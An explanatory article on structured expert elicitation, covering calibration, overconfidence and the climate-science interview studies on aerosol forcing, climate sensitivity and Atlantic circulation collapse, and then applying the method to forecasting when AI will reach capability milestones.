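# Structured expert elicitation: from climate science to forecasting AI milestones

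## What structured expert elicitation is

Structured expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about an uncertain quantity, usually as probabilities. Government agencies, companies and researchers use it when they need a number they cannot yet measure, such as the chance that a nuclear waste store will leak, or how far the planet will warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Climate scientists developed an especially thorough version that uses long individual interviews. In 2009, researchers adapted the questions from one of these climate studies for a survey about when artificial intelligence would reach human level.

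The organizers of an elicitation first write a protocol, a plan covering the questions, their order, the material the experts receive and what happens to their answers. A facilitator then asks the experts the questions and challenges their answers. The questions concern matters of fact. The *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has worked with the method since the late 1970s, explicitly separates these from questions of value. Under this distinction, a toxicologist may estimate how many deaths a pollutant causes, but elected or appointed officials decide how much society should spend to prevent one.

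### Polls, reviews and guesses

An opinion poll estimates how common each view is in a population, so the pollster draws a representative sample. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has led many elicitations on climate, explains that organisers of an elicitation instead want the range of responsible judgement in a field, so they choose people to cover all the major schools of thought. The number of experts who hold each view matters less. A lone dissenter may be right about the physics and everyone else wrong, according to *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009), a U.S. Climate Change Science Program guide that Morgan led.

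Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) point out in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* that elicitation draws on specialists' unpublished knowledge as well as the published work that a literature review summarizes. Morgan gives an example from the interviews. When told that an answer conflicts with a research group's results, an expert will often reply that they know the results but that the group calibrates its instruments badly. A reader of the journals might never learn this. Elicitation produces no new data, and the EPA warns users to keep its results separate from experimental findings. Elicitation describes experts' uncertainty, which only further research can reduce.

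Phoning a trusted professor yields an expert's judgement, but without any safeguards. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) write in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that a structured protocol consults more than one expert, avoids free-form round-table discussion and asks only questions whose answers could, at least hypothetically, be checked against the facts. They call anything looser unscientific. A proper elicitation also records each expert's reasoning, so that an outsider can see whether it fits the evidence.

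### Probability as a degree of belief

Most questions in an elicitation concern a one-time event or a quantity with a single true value that nobody knows, so their probabilities can't be estimated from repeated trials, as a coin's can. Practitioners therefore use subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes something, given all the evidence that person has. Morgan (2006), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, writes it as P(X | i), where X is the event and i is the person's state of information. Two experts who know different things can give the same event different probabilities without either making a mistake. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of probabilities*, write that on this view no "correct" probability exists "in reality" for them to discover.

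Subjective probabilities are not arbitrary, because they must obey the laws of probability and fit the available data. A person who gives rain a probability of 0.7 must give no rain 0.3. If someone has seen many repetitions of the same event, their subjective probability should be close to the observed frequency.

When a quantity could take many values, the facilitator asks for several probabilities. In Morgan's teaching example, a colleague estimates how long a midday drive to the airport will take. The colleague expects it to take between 25 and 65 minutes, with a 0.98 probability of less than 60 and a 0.65 probability of more than 40, which leaves 0.35 for 40 or less.

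| Drive time in minutes | Probability that the drive takes no longer |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 0.98 |
| 65 | 1 |

A curve through these points is a cumulative distribution, which gives, for each value, the probability that the true value is no higher. The same curve also gives quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so the colleague's 35% quantile is 40 minutes and the 98% quantile is 60 minutes. The 50% quantile, or median, lies between the two, at about 45 minutes if a straight line joins those points.

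Suppose the drive then takes 62 minutes. That alone does not show that the colleague judged badly, because the distribution allowed a 2% chance of more than an hour. A hundred drives would be much better evidence. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the colleague is well calibrated, about 35 of the hundred drives will take 40 minutes or less and about two will take over an hour. If fifteen take over an hour, something was wrong with the distribution. Researchers can run the same check across a hundred different questions, each answered once, and use formulas known as scoring rules to turn the comparisons into a grade.

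### Why "likely" is not enough

Many experts would rather say "likely" than give a numerical probability. In the 1990s, the EPA was considering using "likely" and "not likely" in its guidelines on whether a chemical causes cancer in humans. Morgan asked members of the executive committee of the agency's Science Advisory Board, a body of senior outside scientists, to assign probabilities to the two terms. The lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied by a factor of 10,000, and the highest they would call "not likely" varied by a factor of more than 100,000. The two terms overlapped, so one member could call a chemical a likely carcinogen at the same probability that another would call "not likely".

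Only fourteen experts answered, and other evidence suggests that people interpret probability words more consistently. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz reviewed 20 studies in 1990 and found that the average readings of most expressions were fairly stable, with "likely" at 0.69 and "unlikely" at 0.16. They thought a standard dictionary of such words might be possible. Psychologists who commented on the paper disagreed, because readings shift with context. Both findings can hold, since an average may be stable even when individual readings vary widely. Context matters too, as a regulator may consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of cancer large but not the same chance of a late train. Anyone reading a single adviser's report is relying on that person's usage rather than the average.

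The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used a fixed scale in parts of its 2001 report. On that scale, "likely" meant a probability between 0.66 and 0.9, and "very likely" meant 0.9 to 0.99.

In 2003 the American Bar Association warned, in comments that EPA reproduces, that eliciting probability distributions where the science is deeply uncertain risks a "false sense of precision". This is a serious worry when nobody knows enough to judge, but it is an argument against asking experts at all. It doesn't favor vague words over numbers, because vague words would hide the same ignorance and any disagreement among the experts.

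### Availability, anchoring and overconfidence

A belief expressed in numbers can still be a poor one. Psychologists have found that people judge uncertain things using mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead them badly. One shortcut, called availability, is to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. In a 1978 experiment that the U.S. Climate Change Science Program recounts, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues told well-educated Americans that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year in the United States, then asked them to estimate deaths from other causes. The subjects overestimated deaths from botulism, which is very rare but makes the news whenever it kills, and underestimated deaths from stroke, which kills many people without making headlines. Experts may likewise give too much weight to a recent or vivid result and too little to older evidence.

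A second group in the same experiment heard a different opening fact, that electrocution killed about 1,000 people a year, and gave systematically lower estimates. People tend to stay too close to the first number they think of, even when it is plainly meaningless. This is called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed it in 1974 by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asking whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among people who saw a 65. The true figure was 35. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

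Anchoring helps to explain overconfidence, the error that worries practitioners most. In this technical sense, overconfidence means giving ranges so narrow that the truth falls outside them more often than stated. An expert who starts from a best guess and works outwards tends to stop too soon, so facilitators usually ask for the extremes first.

Researchers measure it with questions whose answers they already know, such as the distance between two cities. They ask each person for a range with a 1% chance that the truth lies below it and a 1% chance that it lies above. The surprise index is the share of questions on which the truth falls outside the range, and ideally it is 2%. Morgan summarises 21 sets of results from 11 reports, covering over 10,000 questions in total. Two of the sets used narrower ranges, for which the ideal was 25%. The results for the other 19 are as follows.

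| Surprise index (ideal 2%) | Sets of results |
|---|---|
| 5–10% | 4 |
| 20–25% | 5 |
| 30–39% | 5 |
| 41–50% | 5 |

The median surprise rate is 30%, fifteen times the 2% it should be. Even the best groups were surprised 5% of the time, more than twice as often as they expected.

The two sets left out of the table come from Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler's studies of weather forecasters, whose surprise indices were 27% and 21% against the ideal of 25%. Lichtenstein and her co-authors, in the 1981 version of their review, also judged weather forecasters to be quite well calibrated and noted that they typically had years of experience in assessing probabilities. So overconfidence is not inevitable. But weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting the climate of 2100 or the year a machine will match human abilities.

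How the question is asked also seems to matter. In one of the 11 reports, by David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards, the surprise index was 34% for people who supplied quantiles and 5% for people who gave probabilities for values the researchers had chosen. Each figure is based on fewer than 200 answers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

These were mostly laboratory subjects answering general-knowledge questions, but physicists also seem to have been overconfident in their own field. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past recommended values for the speed of light with the modern one and found that, for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the stated margin of error did not include today's figure. This run of misses is weaker evidence than it looks, because the margins were one standard deviation, which should exclude the true value about a third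 of the time, and successive recommendations shared much of their data. Still, Henrion and Fischhoff found similar results for Planck's constant, Avogadro's number, and the charge and mass of the electron.

### From Delphi to climate

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that a person whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if guided by a single set of subjective probabilities. This gave analysts a reason to treat beliefs as numbers they could calculate with. One of the first formal methods for eliciting expert judgments was Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had developed by the 1960s. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates over several rounds and see one another's answers between rounds.

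By the early 1970s, decision analysts in business and government were using formal elicitation to get the probabilities they needed for their calculations. The method suited nuclear safety because serious reactor accidents are too rare to give usable frequencies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gained the longest experience with it of any federal agency.

Morgan's group worked on air pollution in the same period. For a study published in 1984, it questioned nine atmospheric scientists about how sulphur from a coal-fired power plant spreads and changes in the air, and seven health experts about the harm it does. Only five of the seven could give probabilities. The group then calculated deaths separately for each pairing of an atmospheric scientist with a health expert. An average over all the experts would have hidden which field contributed more of the uncertainty. Morgan reports that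 uncertainty about the health effects completely dominated the result, even though there had been much debate about the atmospheric science.

Climate elicitations go back to at least 1978, when the National Defense University published one. In 1994 the economist William Nordhaus asked specialists how much damage warming would do and found that natural and social scientists gave systematically different answers. A year later Morgan and the physicist David Keith published the first of their interview studies with climate scientists.

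### The order of the work

Practitioners agree more about the sequence of steps than about how best to carry out each one. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) found little empirical evidence behind the recommendations for almost any choice of method. Knol and colleagues, drawing on several earlier protocols, set out seven steps:

1. Characterise the uncertainty and decide whether elicitation suits it.
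2. Settle the scope and the format.
3. Select the experts.
4. Design the protocol.
5. Prepare the session.
6. Elicit the judgements.
7. Combine the answers, if that makes sense, and report them.

In practice, organisers go back and forth between the steps. For example, they may return to the fourth step if a trial interview shows that a question is ambiguous. For climate topics, Morgan estimates that writing and testing the questions takes several months and each interview takes several hours.

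The facilitator begins the interview by explaining the purpose of the study and how its organisers will use the results. The organisers usually publish the experts' names without linking them to particular answers, so that experts can give extreme estimates without fearing their colleagues' reactions. The facilitator then warns the expert about mental shortcuts and overconfidence, and the two agree on exactly what quantity they are discussing. Next, the expert estimates the highest and lowest plausible values, followed by the middle of the distribution. In many studies, the experts later see their own answers beside everyone else's and may revise them.

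## How climate scientists were asked about aerosols and warming

From the 1990s onwards, Morgan and various colleagues ran a series of elicitations on how the climate behaves. One, published in 2006 and adapted for AI in 2009, was about aerosols, the small liquid and solid particles that float in the air. Others covered the planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, the circulation of the Atlantic and the pace of future warming.

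### What aerosols do to sunlight and clouds

Sea spray, desert dust and volcanoes put aerosols into the air naturally. People add more by burning fuel and vegetation, and by activities such as construction and cement-making. The particles scatter some sunlight back to space, which cools the planet. Dark particles such as soot also absorb sunlight and warm the air around them. Aerosols change clouds too, because water vapour condenses on them. When there are more particles, the same amount of water forms more and smaller droplets, and the cloud reflects more sunlight.

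Scientists compare such influences by their radiative forcing, which is the change that an outside factor makes to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. A positive forcing warms the planet and a negative one cools it. Bellouin, Quaas and colleagues (2020), in *Bounding Global Aerosol Radiative Forcing of Climate Change*, give the basic relation as

ΔT = λF

where F is the forcing, ΔT is the eventual change in the average surface temperature, and λ is the number of degrees of warming for each watt per square metre.

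Aerosols make λ hard to work out because they hide part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Suppose greenhouse gases exert a forcing of 3 watts per square metre and aerosols exert −0.5, for a net forcing of 2.5. If aerosols exert −2 instead, the net forcing is only 1, and λ must be two and a half times as large to explain the same warming. (This ignores the heat that the oceans are still taking up.) So the planet will warm much more as greenhouse gases build up if aerosols cool it strongly than if they cool it weakly.

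In 2005 nobody could measure aerosol forcing directly, because it is the difference, averaged over the whole planet, between today's atmosphere and that of 1750, when nobody was recording aerosols. Aerosols also vary far more from place to place than greenhouse gases do. They stay in the lower atmosphere for about five days and travel about 2,000 kilometres in that time, so most of them are in or downwind of cities and industrial regions. Bellouin and colleagues mention aircraft measurements of a dust plume over the ocean which implied that aerosols can change outgoing sunlight locally by more than 100 watts per square metre, while the global average forcing is around 1.

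Models could not settle the size of aerosol forcing either, because a climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes much larger than a single cloud. It has to approximate what happens to the droplets, and modellers did this in different ways. The IPCC's first assessment gave no figure for aerosol forcing. In 2001 the panel still gave no figure for the total, and for the effect of aerosols on clouds it gave a range of −2 to 0 but no best estimate.

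### The judgements of 24 aerosol experts

In 2005 Morgan, Peter Adams and David Keith asked 24 leading atmospheric and climate scientists about the forcing from human-made aerosols, and published the answers the next year in *Elicitation of Expert Judgments of Aerosol Forcing*. They questioned the experts individually and did not press them to agree. They asked about four effects separately. Each expert gave probability distributions for the global average forcing.

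| Effect | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct | Particles scatter and absorb sunlight |
| Semi-direct | Particles that absorb sunlight warm the air, which can thin out the clouds |
| Cloud brightness | More and smaller droplets make a cloud reflect more sunlight |
| Cloud lifetime | Small droplets are slower to fall as rain, so the cloud can last longer and cover more sky |

The experts also estimated the total forcing at the top of the atmosphere and the forcing at the Earth's surface. These differ because soot high in the air can stop sunlight from reaching the ground while still keeping its energy in the climate system.

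The experts agreed most about the direct effect and cloud brightness. They thought the semi-direct effect was small, with all but one giving a best estimate within 0.5 watts per square metre of zero. But they disagreed about whether it warms or cools the planet, and some pairs of experts gave ranges that did not overlap, so each was nearly sure that the other was wrong.

Every best estimate of the total was negative, but the estimates ranged from −0.25 to −2.1. Bellouin and colleagues later quoted almost the same two numbers as a 90% range, which is a mistake, because they are only the lowest and highest of the 24 best estimates. Some of the experts' own ranges included much stronger cooling than −2.1, and some included a net warming. For both the total and the surface, many experts gave ranges much wider than the IPCC's 2001 summary chart had suggested.

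Splitting the total into parts helps locate the disagreement. The experts largely agreed about two of the effects and thought a third was small, so the effect on cloud lifetime probably accounted for much of the spread in the total. Later research fits this reading. By 2020, Bellouin and colleagues had good evidence on how aerosols raise the number of droplets in a cloud, but were less sure how aerosols change the amount of water in clouds and the area they cover.

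### Was the IPCC overconfident?

In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC gave a 90% range of −2.2 to −0.5 for total aerosol forcing. CCSP (2008), a public draft of the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's guide to uncertainty, compared the 24 experts' 90% ranges with it. Thirteen experts put the lower end (the 5% quantile) clearly below the IPCC's, so they gave more weight to very strong cooling than the panel did. Seven put the upper end (the 95% quantile) above the IPCC's. The draft suggests that the panel's range "may be overconfident". It adds that an elicitation of glaciologists on sea-level rise, which had only eight responses at the time, was producing similar results.

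The counts of 13 and 7 show that the experts disagreed with one another, but they don't show that a typical expert was less certain than the IPCC. Suppose that every expert had given a range exactly as wide as the IPCC's, and that half of these ranges lay a little lower than the IPCC's and half a little higher. Then 12 experts would have gone beyond the IPCC's range at the bottom and 12 at the top, for a total of 24, which is more than the actual total of 20. The very wide ranges that some individuals gave are better evidence that a typical expert was less certain.

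The experts' total included the semi-direct and cloud-lifetime effects, which the IPCC's 2007 figure left out because the panel did not then count such adjustments as forcing. Both effects are poorly understood, so including them should widen the range. A panel that spends years reviewing the literature may also end up knowing more than most of its members did at the start, which would justify a narrower range than theirs.

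Later estimates give a rough check on who was right. Those from 2013 onwards include the adjustments that the 2007 figure left out.

| Estimate of total aerosol forcing | Best estimate | 90% range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC 2007 | −1.3 | −2.2 to −0.5 | 1.7 |
| IPCC 2013 | −0.9 | −1.9 to −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Bellouin and colleagues, 2020 | none | −2.0 to −0.4 | 1.6 |
| IPCC 2021 (for 1750 to 2014) | −1.3 | −2.0 to −0.6 | 1.4 |

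None of the later ranges goes as low as −2.2, even though they cover more effects, so the 13 experts who left more room for very strong cooling have gained little support so far. The seven who left more room for weak cooling had some support from the 2013 and 2020 ranges, which both go above −0.5, but the 2021 range does not. On present evidence, the 2007 range was about right or slightly too narrow at the weak-cooling end.

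This is not a proper test of calibration, because nobody has yet measured the true value, and the later ranges also rest partly on expert judgement. Bellouin and colleagues' range came out of a 2018 workshop where 36 specialists still held widely different views. Albright, Proistosescu and Huybers (2021) point out in *Origins of a Relatively Tight Lower Bound on Anthropogenic Aerosol Radiative Forcing* that empirical estimates of the lower limit cluster around either −1.0 or −2.0.

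In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan says that IPCC panels may often produce narrower distributions than individual scientists give when asked separately. He advises the IPCC to elicit judgements from each member of an author team before the team starts working towards a consensus. This seems good advice even if the 2007 range was sound, because readers could see how far the experts initially disagreed and judge whether their discussion gave them good reasons to converge.

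### How far the planet will warm

In the earliest of these studies, *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), Morgan and Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists. They asked about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Morgan explains in his slides that they made this question precise by asking for the change in global average temperature 200 years after the doubling. They also asked about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator.

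All but one of the experts largely agreed about climate sensitivity. They disagreed much more about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, although the two quantities are closely related. CCSP points out that scientists had discussed climate sensitivity widely. There may have been better evidence on it, but the experts also knew the usual published range, so some of the agreement may have come from anchoring. The 1995 results don't show how much each explanation contributed. They do suggest that an organiser should also ask about less familiar quantities, for which experts have no well-known answer.

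Fifteen years later, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, returned to the question of climate sensitivity and also asked how warming would unfold over time. They interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face, using three scenarios in which radiative forcing rose and then settled, at a different level in each. Because the scenarios fixed the forcing, the experts only had to judge how the climate would respond, without predicting how much fuel people would burn or how much of the resulting carbon dioxide would stay in the air.

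All 14 experts ranked the response of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures in all three scenarios, but they disagreed about which source ranked next. For a moderate increase in forcing by 2050, their median estimates of warming since 2000 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C. Some experts' middle 50% probability ranges did not overlap with those of others.

In the highest scenario, the forcing reached 7 watts per square metre in 2200, about what would result from nearly quadrupling carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level. Thirteen of the 14 experts thought it at least as likely as not that the climate would then undergo a "basic state change", or be bound to undergo one, though the group disagreed widely about the temperature in 2050.

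Most of the experts also thought high climate sensitivity was more probable than the IPCC had. In 2007 the panel had said that the value was "likely" to lie between 2 and 4.5 °C. Zickfeld and colleagues took "likely" to mean a two-thirds chance and split the remaining third evenly between the two sides, which gives about a 17% chance of a value above 4.5 °C. Ten of the 14 experts gave a higher figure. Four of the experts had also taken part in 1995. According to Carbon Commentary's *Are standard estimates of 'climate sensitivity' too low?* (2010), all four had since raised their estimates of climate sensitivity, one of them by a lot, though four people are too few to show a trend in the field.

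Later evidence has made high climate sensitivity look less likely. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range, with a 90% chance, of 2 to 5 °C. If the remaining probability is again split evenly, there is about a 17% chance of more than 4 °C and about a 5% chance of more than 5 °C, so the chance of more than 4.5 °C is between 5% and 17%. Most of the 2010 experts put it above 17%. Their caution may have been reasonable at the time, but wider distributions are not automatically better, because an expert who gives too much probability to extreme outcomes is also badly calibrated.

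### Whether the Atlantic circulation could collapse

The most thoroughly documented study of the group dealt with a possible catastrophe, the shutdown of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation. In this circulation, warm surface water flows north, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Rain and meltwater make the surface water of the far north less salty and therefore lighter, so it may sink less readily. Some evidence suggests that the circulation could stop altogether.

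For *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues (2007) interviewed 12 climate scientists between July and September 2004. They had spent two years on a 60-page protocol, held a workshop with experts and tested the whole interview on a senior scientist. The experts received the protocol about two weeks in advance. Each interview took place at the expert's institution and generally lasted five to seven hours, with two interviewers taking notes and a recorder running. The expert could consult papers, simulation results and notes throughout. One of the 12, Stefan Rahmstorf, had helped design the study, but he answered before seeing anyone else's results.

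The interviewers first gave each expert a set of cards naming nine processes, such as the flow of heat between sea and air, and asked the expert to rank them by how much they drive the circulation. This gave the organisers a record of the reasoning behind the forecasts that followed. The interviewers then asked for a probability distribution for the circulation's present strength. The experts' medians ranged from 14 to 18 million cubic metres of water per second, while climate models at the time gave 10 to 30 million. The experts probably agreed because they trusted recent observations, which put the flow between 15 and 18 million.

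The experts no longer agreed when asked about the future, for which they had no observations to rely on. The interviewers presented two scenarios in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, until it had doubled in one and quadrupled in the other, with warming of 2.7 °C and 4 °C respectively by 2100. The experts' median estimates of how much the circulation would weaken by 2100 ranged from 10% to 50% under doubling and from 10% to 70% under quadrupling. Seven experts' 90% ranges for the doubling scenario included a strengthening.

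The organisers also asked each expert for the probability that a collapse would occur or become inevitable by 2100, given different amounts of warming since 2000. They defined a collapse as a loss of more than 90% of the circulation's present strength. Of the eleven experts who answered, three considered a collapse impossible this century at any level of warming in the range they judged.

| Warming by 2100 | Answers of the 11 experts |
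|---|---|
| 2 °C | Four gave a collapse a probability of 5% or more |
| 4 °C | Three gave it 40% or more |
| 6 °C | Six gave it 10% or more, including four who gave it at least 50% |

Two of the four experts at the bottom of the table gave a probability of 90%. By contrast, in a comparison of 11 climate models with quadrupled carbon dioxide, none showed a collapse within 140 years. The experts knew about results of this kind and had reasons to discount them. Most thought that models were very poor at predicting changes in ice sheets, and the simulations left out ice flowing into the sea from Greenland. A summary of model runs would miss this knowledge, which is a good argument for asking experts, but a policymaker still wouldn't know which expert to believe. At 6 °C the answers covered nearly the whole scale from impossible to certain, so much of the disagreement must have come from how the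 experts weighed evidence that was available to all of them.

Even after a day of careful questioning, an expert's stated probability may not be a settled opinion. Zickfeld and colleagues compared each expert's probability of collapse under 4 °C of warming with the distribution the same expert had given for the circulation's strength in 2100. Nine experts were reasonably consistent, but the distributions of two others implied a much lower probability of collapse. Their answers did not strictly contradict each other, because an unstoppable collapse might begin before 2100 and finish later. When the organisers wrote to ask about the difference, one expert said he could not readily reconstruct his thinking but left his answers unchanged, and the other sent no corrections.

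### Would more research narrow the ranges?

The experts in these studies also predicted their own future uncertainty. In the ocean study, each expert designed a 15-year research programme with a budget of $500 million a year, then estimated how it would change the width of their probability distribution for the circulation in 2100. Ten of the 12 gave at least a 60% probability that their uncertainty would shrink, and the other two gave at least an 80% probability that it would not. Only three thought it more likely than not that their uncertainty would fall by half or more. Several experts also gave some probability that the research would make them less certain, as happens when it reveals a process that nobody had considered.

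The 14 climate scientists in the 2010 study were more pessimistic about temperature, and most expected research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly over the next 20 years. The IPCC's 2021 ranges allow a partial check after 11 of those years. For climate sensitivity, the width of the likely range fell from 2.5 °C in 2007 to 1.5 °C in 2021, although the panel had widened it in 2013. This is probably more progress than most of the scientists expected. For aerosols, the width of the 90% range fell only from 1.7 to 1.4 watts per square metre over the same 14 years.

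### What the studies have in common

The organisers interviewed each expert individually and at length, mostly in the expert's own office. CCSP argues that this secures the expert's full attention and lets the interviewer clear up misunderstandings or bring up conflicting evidence, which is much harder by post or online. Individual interviews also keep experts from influencing one another. The drawback is a small number of participants, between 12 and 24 in the studies described here.

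Researchers asked climate scientists mainly about physical quantities. A forcing in watts per square metre or a flow of water has a unit and an agreed meaning, and its value either exists now or will be determined by physical laws. This makes past evidence a fair guide. CCSP warns that estimates of future social and technological conditions deserve less confidence than estimates of physical constants, because the factors that shape those conditions can change over time and depend on one another.

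When a question concerned the future, the organisers stated a scenario. An expert on ocean currents could say what would happen at 4 °C of warming without predicting whether governments would let it get that far. If two experts gave different answers, they were disagreeing about the ocean rather than about politics or the price of coal. But the answers are conditional, so someone else has to supply the probability of each amount of warming to get the overall chance that the currents collapse.

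Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, question whether a single distribution can express what the experts know, especially about a quantity they understand poorly. An expert who knows little may have no definite probability in mind, but the interview will still produce one. CCSP takes the opposite view and advises organisers in most cases not to ask how certain people are of their probabilities, since a probability already expresses uncertainty. It allows an exception for single yes-or-no events, such as the collapse of the Atlantic circulation. Two people may both give such an event a probability of 0.3, one after years of study and the other with hardly any knowledge, and it is then useful to know how easily new information would change each answer. Millner and colleagues' objection seems strongest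 for these events, because experts can at least show ignorance about a quantity such as aerosol forcing by giving a wide distribution.

The organisers published each expert's results separately, under a number instead of a name, so readers can follow one person's reasoning from question to question. In the ocean study, Expert 12 ranked changes in the North Atlantic winds as the most important influence on the circulation's future. He argued that stronger winds would cool the surface water and help it sink. He therefore thought the circulation was almost as likely to strengthen as to weaken moderately if carbon dioxide doubled, and that it could not collapse this century. Expert 2 expected a permanent collapse if carbon dioxide quadrupled, so averaging their answers would describe a future that neither expected.

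A single extreme answer can also distort an average. Near the end of the ocean interviews, the organisers asked experts how much money other areas of climate research should receive each year. For research on social and economic impacts and adaptation, the mean answer was about $4.5 billion. One expert had said $50 billion, and without that answer the mean was $380 million.

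## Deciding whether experts can judge the question, and whom to ask

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation*, separates topics on which somebody knows enough to make an informed prediction from topics on which nobody does. Organisers have to decide which kind of topic they have before they invite anyone, and this is harder for the date of an AI milestone than it was for questions about aerosols.

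### Knowing a subject and predicting it

People can know a subject well and still be poor at predicting it. In his slides, Morgan advises organisers to be more doubtful that experts can judge a question the more it depends on how people behave and the less science and well-tested models can settle it. There is good evidence for this doubt. In the late 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who made almost 28,000 predictions. According to The Living Library's *The Good Judgment Project*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing.

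*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on psychological research to list the conditions under which experts do well or badly. These are some of them.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They find out whether they were right | They get no feedback |
| The task recurs | The task is unique |
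| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only their impressions |
| They can split the problem into parts | They have to judge it whole |

The climate scientists did not meet all of these conditions either, since nobody can yet tell them whether they were right about 2100. But they were judging physical things, had measurements and models to work from, and could split the total aerosol forcing into four effects. For the date of human-level AI, Armstrong and Sotala found that only one condition on their full list clearly favoured the experts, which was that everyone expects some errors.

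Armstrong and Sotala also compared 95 published predictions of human-level AI and mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that they had apparently mistaken a spreadsheet column showing how each person reached a prediction for one showing who was an expert, and both agreed. Their argument from the nature of the task doesn't depend on that comparison.

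### Why a milestone is harder than a forcing

Human-made aerosols exerted a definite forcing in 2005, which no later decision by a company or government could change. The date of an AI milestone, however, depends on how much companies invest, what regulators allow and whether rival laboratories race or hold back. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of these factors. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and wrote that such people are experts in AI research but may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors.

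The technical side is uncertain too. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. Hardly anyone tries to predict when an insight will come, and Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was then unproved. A forecaster who expects AI to arrive once computers reach a certain speed assumes that no further insight is needed, and they found that many forecasters never argued for this assumption.

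When very little is known, EPA suggests having experts build and rank scenarios, because probabilities would look more precise than anyone could defend. It does mention one elicitation that succeeded without any past cases to draw on, a 1974 study of whether a Mars landing would spread microbes. The agency thinks the study may have worked because it was a technical exercise and few outside groups had a stake in it. AI milestones also lack past cases, but many people have a stake in the answer.

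### The case from measured trends

The best reply to these doubts is that AI forecasters now have something to measure. Computing power grew at a fairly steady rate for decades because the work of many engineers averaged out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since produced a similar series for AI performance. It estimates the longest software task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

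From the first of these models to the last, the task length doubled about every five months. An expert can extrapolate that trend, but METR's error range for the last model is 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5 hours, the doubling time was about five and a half months, and another year at that rate would multiply the task length by a little over four. If it was 66 hours, the doubling time was three and a half months, and another year would multiply the task length by almost eleven.

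Short-term forecasts of measured quantities have been reasonably accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a group's median forecasts with the year's results on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Four medians were close, but the fifth, for a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had ignored the existing trend, and many had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking tasks. The second error was about corporate behaviour, where Morgan would expect forecasters to have trouble.

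There are two reasons to trust the trends less over longer periods. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. A milestone defined by real work could come later than a benchmark trend suggests. The trends also depend on human choices. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping METR's line going up. Its rise could slow if they stopped spending.

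### Asking "if" before "when"

Organisers can reduce the amount of human behaviour that experts have to predict by specifying some of it in the question. In the 2010 climate study, the organisers did this by fixing the paths of radiative forcing. AI experts can likewise judge what systems will be able to do if spending on computing keeps growing at its present rate, or if it levels off.

Other people then supply the probability of each condition. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI expert gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2032 if investment keeps growing and 10% if it stalls. An economist who thinks continued growth 60% likely would combine the numbers as follows:

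0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

A more pessimistic economist, who puts the chance of growth at 20%, would get 0.18 from the same technical judgement. If the AI expert had given only an overall figure, nobody could tell how much of it came from a guess about investors.

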